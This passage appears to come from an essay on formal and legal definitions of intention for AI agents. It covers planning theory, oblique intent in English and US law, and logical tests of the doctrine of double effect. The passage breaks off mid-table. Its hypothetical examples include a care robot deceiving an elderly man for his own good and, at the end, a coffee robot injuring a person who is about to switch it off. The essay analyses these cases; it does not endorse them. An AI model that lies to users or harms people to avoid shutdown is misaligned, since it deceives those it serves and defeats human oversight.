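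None of these roles requires a utility function, so Bratman's theory avoids some of the problems with the earlier definitions. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whether Ashton's plane bomber intends to collect the insurance money can depend on the utility of an impossible outcome in which the insurer pays out even though the plane never exploded. On Bratman's theory, he intends to collect the money because he plans how to claim it and will chase the insurer if it doesn't pay.

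Commitment also matters when two plans are equally good. If the kitchen has two identical espresso machines, expected utility gives the robot no reason to prefer either, before or after it chooses. A robot that reconsidered its choice at every step could waste the morning walking between them. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, describes the aim as a balance between acting too hastily and reconsidering so often that nothing gets done.

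### The two bombers

In Bratman's best-known example, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, two bombers both want to weaken an enemy country. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about their deaths but concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

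The three roles distinguish the two men. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is open, whereas Strategic Bomber only needs to work out how to destroy the plant. Dropping leaflets that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school would conflict with Terror Bomber's plan but not with Strategic Bomber's. If the bombs hit their targets but the children survive, Terror Bomber has a reason to send another plane, while Strategic Bomber has done what he set out to do. Strategic Bomber expected the children to die, but their deaths played none of the three roles in his planning.

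Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test gives the same verdicts. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would have no need to bomb the school, but Strategic Bomber would still bomb the plant. Bratman's theory reaches this result without utilities, and it also predicts how each man will behave if his first attempt fails. (It doesn't settle whether Terror Bomber needs the children dead or only needs them to seem dead, which is an instance of the closeness problem.)

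Di Nucci objects in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the story leaves out too much about what the bombers believe. If they agree about what would weaken the enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber set out to kill children at all, and that choice may be what makes him morally worse. But Di Nucci is objecting to the use of the example to support the doctrine of double effect. Bratman was mainly interested in the bombers' psychology, and their plans differ regardless of why they adopted them.

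A harder problem comes from Strategic Bomber's worrying. He considered the deaths and chose a plan that included them, so why doesn't he intend the whole package? Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents this as a conflict between three plausible claims:

- A rational agent can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
- A rational agent's decision covers all the important side effects it considered.
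- An agent intends whatever it decides to do.

Bratman rejects the last claim. A decision ends deliberation, so it has to include the chosen option's drawbacks, but an intention guides later planning, where those drawbacks may not matter. He adds that personal policies can keep people from intending some of what they decide to bring about.

Rozeboom replies that somebody without such a policy would still have no reason to leave the side effects out. He proposes that people give an action a purpose as soon as they start considering it. Suppose a mother is deciding whether to ask for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that asking would also distract her supervisor from a colleague's poor work, and she would welcome that. While she deliberates, her intention is still to ask *in order to see the parade*, if she decides to ask. Deciding to ask removes the condition but doesn't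 add the distraction to her intention.

A planning program that scores complete plans, including any harms they cause, also chooses a plan and its effects as a package. If Rozeboom is right, what the program intends depends on the goal it was planning for, not on everything that affected the score.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned much of Bratman's theory into a formal logic that defines intention in terms of belief, goals and time. In this logic, a possible world is a complete course of events. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. It chooses the worlds it wants to be in from among these, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds.

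An agent has a persistent goal of p if

1. it has the goal that p will become true later,
2. it believes that p is false now, and
3. it will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of doing it immediately after believing that one is about to do it. The definition requires this belief because of cases like that of Louis, the driver who ran over his uncle by accident. Louis didn't believe that he was about to kill his uncle, so the accident didn't fulfil his intention. Similarly, to intend an outcome is to have a persistent goal of bringing it about by some series of actions, having believed beforehand that one would do something that led to it.

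Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that follows the third condition strictly as "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque also allow commitments that depend on a reason, so the agent can drop them if the reason disappears. For example, a coffee robot can abandon its plan to get into the kitchen if somebody hands it a cup of coffee.

Cohen and Levesque required their theory to let agents expect side effects without intending all of them, according to *Cohen and Levesque*, a short 1994 guide to the theory. Their standard example is a patient who goes to the dentist for a filling and believes it will hurt. If intentions were simply goals, the patient would intend the pain, because anything true in all the worlds an agent has chosen is a goal. The patient has chosen worlds in which the dentist fills the tooth, and every such world the patient considers possible contains pain.

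The third condition is meant to block this. If the patient learns about anaesthetics, the goal of being in pain disappears, although the patient isn't yet in pain and still could be, so the goal wasn't persistent. Creel lists several versions of the inference from a persistent goal of p to one of q, and none is valid. Even the strongest, in which the agent is always certain that p will always bring q, fails because the tooth might fall out before the appointment. The patient would then give up on the filling, and on the pain with it, even though pain was still possible.

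But the conclusion can still be true even though the inference is invalid, because condition 3 depends on what the agent actually goes on to do, not on what it would have done if its beliefs had changed. If the patient never hears about anaesthetics, has the filling and suffers as expected, then the patient had pain as a goal from the start and kept that goal until the pain arrived, so the goal meets all three conditions. Likewise, if Strategic Bomber never doubts that the children will die, and they do, he had a persistent goal that they die. Creel notes that the definition solves the side-effect problem in many cases but not perfectly, as Cohen and Levesque admit.

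Munindar Singh found other problems, which Creel tries to repair. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent pursues a goal forever, so an agent with a persistent goal must eventually drop it. It can do so only when it believes that it has succeeded or never will. If it never comes to believe that success is impossible, it must at some point believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs about the matter are reliable, it will have succeeded. Singh's example was the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of Mount Everest. If an agent with this goal has reliable beliefs about it and never comes to believe it is impossible, the logic implies that Kohl will get there, even if nobody tries to bring it about.

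Singh also showed that an agent can't intend to repeat an action it has just completed, because condition 2 requires the agent to believe the action has not just happened. Creel answers that agents intend actions for their results. A woodcutter who has just swung an axe can intend another swing because it will deepen the cut.

### Outcomes that hold in the same worlds

One inference in Creel's list is valid, namely that if p and q are logically equivalent, an agent with a persistent goal of p also has a persistent goal of q. This is hard to avoid in a logic that represents an outcome by the set of worlds in which it occurs. Such a logic treats two outcomes that occur in exactly the same worlds as one outcome.

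A small model of the dentist case shows how side effects get back in.

| World | Dentist fills the tooth | Patient is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No |

The patient aims for world 1. In the simplest logic, an agent intends whatever is true in every world it aims for, so the patient intends the pain. According to *Hyperintensional Intention*, Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein improved on this in 2023 by adding the agent's decision problem, which divides the worlds into the options the agent is choosing between. Here the options are having the filling (world 1) and not having it (worlds 2 and 3). The agent can intend an outcome only if it occurs in every world of some options and in no world of the others. Pain occurs in world 2 but not in world 3, and both belong to the same option, so the patient doesn't intend the pain.

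Removing world 2 means that the tooth will hurt only if the dentist fills it. The pain and the filling then occur only in world 1. They are therefore equivalent in the logic, which now implies that the patient intends the pain, even though the patient's reason for going to the dentist hasn't changed.

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Daniil Khaitovich and Aybüke Özgün give a similar example. A citizen pays her taxes to stay out of legal trouble, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. She pays her taxes in exactly the worlds where the monarch spends her tax money on ceremonies, but she intends only to pay them. Khaitovich and Özgün's explanation is that she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money.

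In another of their examples, a customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk has to pick the right ticket from a pile of 48, one for each combination of hour and platform. The clerk is looking for a number and isn't trying to send the customer to platform 2. But exactly 24 of the tickets are for trains from platform 2, so under Beddor and Goldstein's definition the clerk intends the customer to leave from that platform.

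### Adding the decision problem separately

Khaitovich and Özgün's solution is to stop defining a decision problem by sets of worlds. They treat each problem as a basic object and add a function, s, that gives the set of problems that a statement at least partly solves. An agent intends p if

1. p is true in every world the agent aims for, and
2. the agent's decision problem is in s(p).

The tax example involves two problems, whether to pay and how to spend the revenue. "Her taxes are paid" helps to solve the first, and "her taxes go on ceremonies" helps to solve the second. Both statements are true in every world the citizen aims for, but she faces only the first problem, so she intends only to pay. Somebody who faced both problems together would intend both outcomes. The logic is "hyperintensional" because it can distinguish statements that are true in exactly the same worlds.

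On this account, an agent can intend p without intending q, even when q follows from p or the two are necessarily equivalent. But an agent that intends p doesn't intend not-p. An agent intends p and q together if and only if it intends each of them, whereas Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals neither combine nor separate in this way. If an agent intends p, p necessarily brings about q, and q helps to solve the agent's decision problem, then the agent also intends q.

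This last rule can give the wrong result for Strategic Bomber. He thought hard about the children's deaths, so one might include whether they die in his decision problem. If the bombing is certain to kill them, the rule then implies that he intends their deaths. To avoid this, we have to say that his problem is only how to weaken the enemy, and that he considered the deaths but they are not part of the solution. That description is sensible, but it already relies on a distinction between what he is trying to achieve and what he merely foresees. We can use the logic to work out the consequences of this distinction, but not to decide how to draw it.

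Khaitovich and Özgün also prove that their axioms are sound and strongly complete for the models they define. Soundness means that everything the axioms prove is true in all these models. Strong completeness means that one can use the axioms to derive from a set of premises any conclusion that holds in every model where the premises hold. The theorem doesn't show that the models are right about intention, or help an investigator identify an agent's decision problem.

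The logic also has no operators for time or belief, so it can't express how an agent keeps or revises an intention. Explaining this was much of the appeal of planning. Khaitovich and Özgün suggest adding belief and intention revision in future work.

### Agents without explicit plans

Ward and colleagues object that logics of this kind are unsuitable for judging what machine-learning systems intend, because they usually take intention as a primitive notion and don't easily accommodate statistical learning. The first objection applies to Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, and to Rao and Georgeff's, which has separate basic operators for belief, desire and intention. It applies less to Cohen and Levesque's, which defines intention in terms of beliefs and goals, though it takes goals as given, much as the rival definitions take utilities as given.

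The second complaint is more serious. A trained neural network may turn observations into actions without storing a goal or a list of steps. The formal definitions give no method for finding such a network's chosen worlds or its decision problem.

The planning theorists answer in part that they were describing how to build agents. Cohen and Levesque present their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Creel cites an industrial robotics application and STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of agents, both of which grew out of Cohen and Levesque's theory. The Procedural Reasoning System, which represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately, was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle. An investigator can examine the plans in a system like this directly, without first estimating a utility function.

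Defenders of the plan-based account can reply that it also applies to learned policies, because Bratman defined intention by what it does and not by how an agent stores it. Creel quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that we may ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If a trained robot looks for another way in when the kitchen is locked, avoids anything that would prevent it from making coffee and tries again after a spill, there is good reason to say it intends to make coffee, whether or not it contains an explicit plan. That reason is weaker if the robot saw locked doors and spilled cups throughout its training, since it may have learned a separate response to each.

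## Near-certain side effects treated as intended

A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. On Bratman's theory he doesn't intend to kill them, because their deaths don't help his plan. If they all survived, he would still claim the money. The same is true under the counterfactual definitions. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause serious harm, so if the courts used any of these definitions, the bomber could admit all of this and still not be guilty of murder.

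Criminal lawyers avoid this result by recognising two kinds of intent. A person has direct intent if they act to bring about a result, either as an end or as a means. They have oblique intent if they knew the result was virtually certain to follow as a side effect. The plane bomber is a standard example of oblique intent and appears in *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales. Ashton considers oblique intent especially important for algorithms, which are more likely to do harm while single-mindedly pursuing another goal than by aiming to do harm.

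### Four levels of culpability

A criminal code can also deal with the bomber without calling the deaths intended. The *Model Penal Code*, a template from the American Law Institute that many US states have adopted at least in part, distinguishes four levels of culpability. The table applies them to Bob, who burned down his garage with Alice's car inside.

| Level | The person's attitude to the result | Bob's case |
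|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing it is their conscious object | He lights the fire to destroy the car |
| Knowingly | They are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it | He lights the fire for the insurance, knowing that the car is inside |
| Recklessly | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act | He knows the car may well be inside and doesn't check |
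| Negligently | They should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross departure from reasonable care | It never occurs to him that the car may be inside, though it should |

Each offence can specify the level the prosecution must prove, and proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one. If an offence doesn't specify a level, recklessness is enough. The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so the plane bomber kills the passengers knowingly but not intentionally. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* keeps the four levels but calls the first one "intentionally".

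### Virtual certainty

English judges widened the meaning of intention, but for decades they disagreed about how sure the defendant had to be that harm would follow. In 1960 it was enough that a driver foresaw death or serious injury as a likely result of driving off with a policeman clinging to his car. In 1974 three judges upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the children inside. One required her to have foreseen a high probability of death or serious injury, another a probability, and the third a serious risk. The Court of Appeal raised the standard to virtual certainty in *R v Nedrick* (1986). The present test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998), which reviews these earlier cases.

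Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. In such cases, a jury can't find intention unless it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

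A jury that is sure the result was virtually certain, and that the defendant knew this, may still decide that the defendant didn't intend it. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2003 that *Woollin* did not equate foresight of a virtual certainty with intention. The Law Commission's *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005) calls the jury's freedom "moral elbow-room", which a formula that returns yes or no can't reproduce.

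### The bomb that might not go off

Suppose the plane bomber knows that his type of bomb fails half the time. The deaths are no longer virtually certain, so the *Woollin* test doesn't cover him, but it would be absurd for an unreliable bomb to save him from a murder conviction. A 1998 draft bill dealt with this by counting a result as intended if the defendant knew it would happen "if he were to succeed in his purpose of causing some other result". If the bomber succeeds in blowing up the plane, the passengers are certain to die, so under the bill he intends their deaths.

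Used alone, this wording has the opposite fault. The legal scholar J. C. Smith pointed out that Woollin had no other purpose, except to vent his anger. Someone who threw a baby in a rage, certain that it would die, would therefore not intend the death. In 2005 the Law Commission proposed combining the two tests, so that a person would intend a result if they acted

1. in order to bring it about,
2. knowing that it was virtually certain to happen, or
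3. knowing that it would be virtually certain if they succeeded in causing some other result.

Neither wording became law, and in 2015 the Law Commission recommended that a new statute on non-fatal offences should not define intention. The definition of intention may soon matter more for homicide, because in 2026 the Law Commission proposed a new offence of first-degree murder for unlawful killings with the intention to kill.

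### Ashton's requirements and definitions

Ashton wanted definitions of intent for algorithms to follow the law, partly so that developers would not impose their own idea of intent on everyone else. Ashton lists twelve requirements:

1. The agent is aware of the result, or could be.
2. It could have acted differently.
3. It does act. Nobody intends to win a lottery before buying a ticket.
4. Its action causes the result.
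5. It foresees that the action can have this effect.
6. A directly intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely.
7. An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the necessary means.
8. Side effects can be obliquely intended if they are extremely likely.
9. Intending a future result requires a commitment to act.
10. The agent's own judgements of causation and foreseeability are the ones that count.
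11. The agent must have the intention when it acts.
12. Intention doesn't depend on success.

Under Ashton's own definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit or implicit, and it is implicit if some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends counting implicit aims by saying that courts already infer aims from actions. For example, if a man points a gun he knows is loaded at somebody's head and fires, he can hardly deny that he aimed to hurt them.

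Taken literally, though, the clause makes almost every foreseen risk directly intended. A woman who drives to work when she could have walked makes a car crash more likely, so she would directly intend to crash. The plane bomber would also directly intend the deaths, which would make oblique intent redundant. The clause is more convincing as a rule about evidence than as part of a definition.

Another definition covers ulterior intent, which means intending now to do something later. An agent has ulterior intent if it foresees a situation in which it would intend a result and is already committed to acting on that intent if the situation arises. A program that stops learning after its release is arguably committed to everything its policy prescribes. Ashton notes the odd consequence that releasing such a program could already be an attempted crime.

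In a companion paper, Ashton uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of direct intent instead and adds a formal definition of oblique intent. Suppose an agent directly intends the outcome Y = y by doing *a*, and X is a different variable. The agent obliquely intends X = x if at least one of these conditions holds:

(a) Pr(X = x if *a*) > C

(b) Pr(X = x and Y = y if *a*) / Pr(Y = y if *a*) > C

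C is a threshold between 0 and 1, and the probabilities are the agent's own. Condition (a) covers side effects that are nearly certain to follow from the act. Condition (b) covers those that are nearly certain if the agent achieves its aim, as in the draft bill of 1998. Ashton gives a matching pair of conditions for influence diagrams.

### The plane bomber's intentions in numbers

The earlier calculation for the plane bomber, with 100 for the payout and 1 for shopping, left out the passengers' deaths. Ashton's model also gives these a negative value, k, which Ashton does not specify. If the bomb is certain to work, a man who maximises utility will plant it only if k is at least −99. With k = −20, for example, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80.

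| Outcomes fixed as if he had planted the bomb | Utility of shopping | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| Deaths | 1 − 20 = −19 | No |
| Payout | 1 + 100 = 101 | Yes |
| Explosion, and so the payout and deaths too | 1 + 100 − 20 = 81 | Yes |
| Payout and deaths | 1 + 100 − 20 = 81 | Yes, but not minimal |

He directly intends to collect the payout, and to blow up the plane as a means to it. He doesn't directly intend the deaths, which would give him no reason to go shopping instead if they were going to happen anyway. But their probability if he plants the bomb is 1, which is above any threshold, so he obliquely intends them by condition (a). (Ashton's list of obliquely intended results includes "D = 0", which would mean that the passengers survive. This must be a misprint for D = 1.)

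Suppose that the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding. Planting it is worth 0.015 × 80 = 1.2, still slightly more than shopping. The probability of the deaths is 0.015, far too low to meet condition (a) with any sensible threshold. Condition (b) uses the probability of the deaths given that he gets his money. The payout has a probability of 0.015, and so does the payout together with the deaths, so this conditional probability is 0.015/0.015 = 1 and the deaths are obliquely intended.

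Neither condition uses k, so an investigator doesn't have to work out how the agent felt about the deaths. This is a considerable practical advantage when the agent is a program whose utility function is unknown or meaningless for that outcome. Under condition (a), the investigator needs to know only that the agent had some aim, while condition (b) also requires knowing what the aim was. To show that the owner of the 1.5 percent bomb obliquely intended the deaths under (b), the investigator must first show that he wanted the insurance money or the explosion.

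Ashton's definition requires the agent to aim at something, so it also does not cover a man who throws a baby in a rage, certain that it will die. If he gets satisfaction only from the throwing itself, he directly intends no outcome, and neither of Ashton's conditions applies. The Law Commission's proposed 2005 wording covers him because knowing that a result is virtually certain is enough.

### Choosing the threshold

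"Virtually certain" and "practically certain" don't correspond to a specific probability, and Ashton doesn't suggest one for the threshold C. Any choice of C creates a sharp boundary. If C is 0.99, an act with a 0.991 probability of killing someone counts as an intentional killing, but an act with a 0.989 probability doesn't.

A high threshold also excludes some very dangerous conduct. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn discussed a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist may not have foreseen this death as a virtual certainty, so he may not be guilty of murder. Lord Steyn accepted the result because the terrorist could still be convicted of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

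German law extends intention well below near-certainty. Its third degree of intent, as the Law Commission describes it, covers a result that the defendant foresaw as merely possible and accepted. In one example, two robbers strangle a man with a leather belt to subdue him, realising that he might die. Lowering C far enough to include them would also include many people who are only reckless. The probability they assigned to the man's death also can't show whether they accepted it or trusted that he would survive.

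A program may repeat a small risk thousands of times. Ashton raises this point about recklessness, but it also complicates oblique intent. Suppose each of a program's decisions has an independent 0.5 percent chance of seriously injuring someone. Over 1,000 decisions, the probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.993. With C = 0.99, the program doesn't obliquely intend an injury by any single decision, but it does by following its policy. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a million cars and is sure that somebody will die in one of them obliquely intends a death, though few people would say that it intends to kill.

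### Harmless and unavoidable side effects

Many of the side effects that pass Ashton's test are trivial. The plane bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton finds slightly strange but unimportant. A patient who goes to the dentist obliquely intends the pain, which is the conclusion Cohen and Levesque had tried to avoid. Such examples are a weak objection to a legal concept, because courts ask about intention only when an offence covers the result, and oblique intent isn't supposed to explain why anyone acted.

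Outcomes that the agent couldn't have prevented are a bigger problem. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of six people in danger, five die whether or not the agent pulls the lever. Under the formal conditions, an agent that pulls it to save the sixth would obliquely intend the other five deaths, because they have probability 1 if it pulls. Ashton's fourth requirement and an informal version of the definition both avoid this by requiring that the action cause the result, but the formal conditions don't.

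One could repair these definitions by also requiring that some alternative would have made the side effect less likely. The five deaths would no longer count as intended, while the deaths on the plane still would, since nobody would have died if the owner had gone shopping. But this repair would excuse a marksman who is certain that the rest of the firing squad will kill the prisoner anyway. Requiring the act to be an actual cause of the side effect in the agent's own model may work better.

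### The surgeon and the burning attic

A surgeon who operates to save a patient's life is certain to wound the patient. Ashton says one can treat the wound as directly intended, because it is a means of reaching the diseased organ, or as obliquely intended. Either way, the surgeon isn't culpable. On this view, the excuse lies outside the definition of intent, in the doctrine of double effect or in a defence such as necessity, which excuses some intentional acts.

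An English case about conjoined twins raised the question of whether a near-certain side effect is intended. Surgeons could save the stronger twin only by an operation that was certain to kill the weaker one. The hospital trust's lawyer argued that the death would be a side effect of the surgeons' real purpose and therefore not murder. The stronger twin's lawyer relied on a textbook's argument that doctors in such cases intend the death, but that the law permits what they do. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the judges, found it unnecessary to choose between the two analyses. In 2005 the Law Commission agreed with the textbook about doctors who give dying patients painkillers that they know will shorten the patients' lives.

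Keeping excuses separate lets one establish what an agent intended without first deciding whether its action was right. But the Law Commission wouldn't apply this approach to every case. In an example from Lord Goff, a father trapped in a burning attic throws his daughter out of the window towards a crowd below, and she dies of her injuries. Suppose he thought she had a 2 percent chance of surviving the fall and no chance of surviving the fire. He then put the probability that the fall would kill her at 0.98, which meets condition (a) if C is 0.95. The Law Commission thought it contrary to common sense to say that he intended to kill her, even if he had a defence. It therefore added a proviso to its proposed definition that nobody intends a result that it was their specific purpose to avoid.

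Ashton's definition gives the same result because the side effect must involve a different variable from the intended outcome. The father directly intends that his daughter live, so her death can't be a side effect. But he may also be sure that the fall will injure her badly even if she lives. If the model has a separate variable for injury, he obliquely intends the injury and would need a defence, because in English law an intention to cause serious harm is enough for murder.

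The legal philosopher John Finnis suggested keeping the narrow meaning of intention and widening the definition of murder to include doing something that one is sure will kill, without lawful justification or excuse. The plane bomber would then be guilty and the father could be innocent, without anyone having to say that either intended a death. This is close to the Model Penal Code's approach of treating knowledge as a separate level, and it suits software well because a program's aims and its predictions can be looked for separately. Finnis's definition would still need something like the "if he were to succeed" wording, because a man whose bomb has a 1.5 percent chance of working isn't sure that anyone will die.

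Whether or not near-certain side effects are called intended, a test of near-certainty can't replace a judgement about excuses. If designers prohibited a program from obliquely intending any injury, it could never operate on a patient or throw a child clear of a fire.

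## Double effect as a test of an agent's plan

A program that operates on patients or rescues people from fires will sometimes cause harm that it foresees, so it needs a rule for when it may do so. The doctrine of double effect, an old candidate for such a rule, permits some harms as side effects that it would forbid as ends or means, provided the action does enough good. Several research groups have turned the doctrine into a test that a program can run on its own plans.

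### The four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doctrine of double effect to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that nobody may kill in self-defence. Aquinas replied in the *Summa Theologica* that "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended". He argued that people under attack may kill the attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need.

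Joseph Mangan's version, from 1949, has four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

On the usual reading, a bystander who turns the trolley onto the side track meets all four conditions. Someone who pushes a man in front of the trolley fails the third, because hitting the man is what stops the trolley. Likewise, the doctrine prohibits the attack by Bratman's Terror Bomber but can permit the one by his Strategic Bomber.

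The doctrine doesn't excuse every unintended harm. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, a 2022 survey, reports the criticism that it permits bad acts as long as nobody intends them, but the fourth condition rules out the worst of these. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to relieve the pain, but that relief doesn't justify a death.

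Some versions also require the agent to look for a less harmful way of doing the same good. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* includes this in its second condition, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they do to civilians. Versions also differ in how strictly they limit harmful means. Catholic tradition never allows killing an innocent person as a means, while a secular version may only require a stronger justification for a harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

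### A version in logic

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states the doctrine's conditions in a form that a theorem prover can check. The lower layer of its logic records which facts hold at each moment and which facts each action starts or ends. The upper layer adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends, at time t, for φ to be true.

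The operators matter because ordinary logic allows one name to be replaced with another name for the same thing. Louis wants to kill his uncle, and the pedestrian he runs over is his uncle, but he doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian. If intending were an ordinary relation between Louis and his victim, replacing "his uncle" with "the pedestrian" would prove that he does intend it.

Let Γ be the background information, including facts about the agent, and let μ(f, y) be the utility of fact f at time y. An action at time t passes the test, looking ahead as far as time H, if it satisfies these clauses:

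- **F1.** Γ does not prove that the action is forbidden.
- **F2.** The action's net utility is above a threshold γ. For each moment from t + 1 to H, one adds the utilities of the facts that the action starts, subtracts those of the facts that it ends, and sums the results.
- **F3a.** Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 would still hold without the other good effects.
- **F3b.** Γ does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
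- **F4.** Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

Under the second half of F3a, good effects that an agent didn't aim at can't justify its action. Suppose an agent turns the trolley onto one man to spare a rare flower on the main track, where five people are also standing. Sparing the flower doesn't outweigh the man's death, so the action fails the test even though it saves five people.

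F1 and F3b, by contrast, require only the absence of a proof. If Γ contains nothing about an agent's bad intentions, the agent passes F3b. A completely opaque system would still fail the test, because F3a requires a proof that it intends something good.

For F4, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every statement in Γ that mentions the people or things involved in the first effect. If the second effect then fails to occur, the first counts as a means to it. This test is close to Thomson's thought experiment in which the man on the side track vanishes.

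Two simulated trolley cases have two people on the main track instead of five. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push one person in front of the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. Counting each death once, either action gains 1 compared with doing nothing.

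The program starts with an obligation to save the two people. A rule of the logic turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention, so the program intends to save them. Nothing in Γ gives it an intention to kill the third person, and both actions pass F1 to F3b. If we delete the third person, flipping the switch still saves the two, but pushing can't. Pushing therefore fails F4, the only clause on which the cases differ. The check takes a few seconds.

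Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the deletion test a first cut and note that it gives strange results when the two effects involve the same object. This is common in medicine. Suppose a drug cures a patient and makes her hair fall out. If we delete the patient, there is no cure, so her hair loss counts as a means to it and F4 forbids the treatment.

They also describe a fifth condition, which no earlier formal treatment had included: if the action has bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act. They leave this out of the formal test because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

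Adding the fifth condition would make the test stricter. So would requiring every action an agent takes to pass, or requiring it to pass in every situation. A longer horizon H can make the test easier to pass, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say it makes the test stricter. F2 counts a lasting benefit again at every moment, so an action whose only effect is a permanent benefit of 0.2 per moment scores 0.4 over two moments, which is below the threshold of 0.5, but 0.6 over three.

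### Triple effect

According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, most philosophers accept turning the trolley in the loop variant, as do participants in experiments. But the doctrine of double effect seems to forbid it, because the man's body stops the trolley. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with such cases. It distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about an effect from acting *because of* that effect.

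Kamm describes a host who wants to have fun at a party but won't give one if it means cleaning up alone. The host expects the guests to feel indebted and help. The host gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm thinks the agent in the loop case likewise turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

The formal definitions of intention give different answers on whether the host intends the guests to feel indebted. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to the host and cleaning up alone is worth −12. The party is then worth 10 with the guests' help and −2 without it, and no party is worth 0. Under the 2018 definition and Ward and colleagues', we hold the guests' indebtedness fixed and cancel the party. Cancelling is still worth 0, less than the party's 10, so the host doesn't intend the indebtedness, as Kamm says. The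 2015 definition instead removes the indebtedness from the diagram. If nobody then helps, the host would no longer give the party, so the indebtedness counts as intended.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat triple effect as a weaker version of their test, in which harm may be a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. This version keeps F3b and drops F4. In their simulation, pushing the man fails only F4, so the weaker test would permit pushing him as well as turning the trolley in the loop. Kamm's distinction was not supposed to permit the push. The weaker test does so because the program's intentions come from its obligations, and therefore include its goal but not the steps it takes to get there.

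### A version in causal models

*The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas* (Bentzen, 2016) reduces the doctrine to checking whether a certain formula is true in a model of actions, causes, intentions and utilities. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library for robots that includes a similar test.

HERA uses causal models with yes-or-no variables. The modeller assigns utilities to actions and consequences and lists what the agent intends by each action. HERA then checks that the act itself isn't bad, that the agent intends something good and nothing bad, that no harm is a means to a good effect, and that the action's consequences have a positive total utility. It counts a harm as a means if the good effect disappears when an intervention removes the harm but leaves the action in place.

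Lindner and colleagues apply this to three cases. In the basic trolley case, the five would still live if the one man survived, so his death is a side effect. The total is 5 − 1 = 4, and HERA permits throwing the switch.

The second case is an overloaded boat that will sink, drowning all four people aboard, unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea. HERA permits this too, since the boat would stay afloat even if he survived in the water. (His death doesn't reduce the total either, because he would have drowned anyway.)

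In the third case, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in a junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, and his health improves. His false belief has a utility of −1, and his improved health has a utility of 5. But he wouldn't exercise without the false belief, so the belief is a means to better health, and HERA forbids the lie.

It is odd that the test permits drowning a man but forbids a lie told for somebody's own good. It permits the drowning only because it treats the man's death as separate from his going overboard, which is the closeness problem again.

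HERA's test for means and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's can disagree. Suppose a coffee robot injures a person who is about to switch it off.

| Action | Delete the victim | Cancel only the harm |
|---|---|---|
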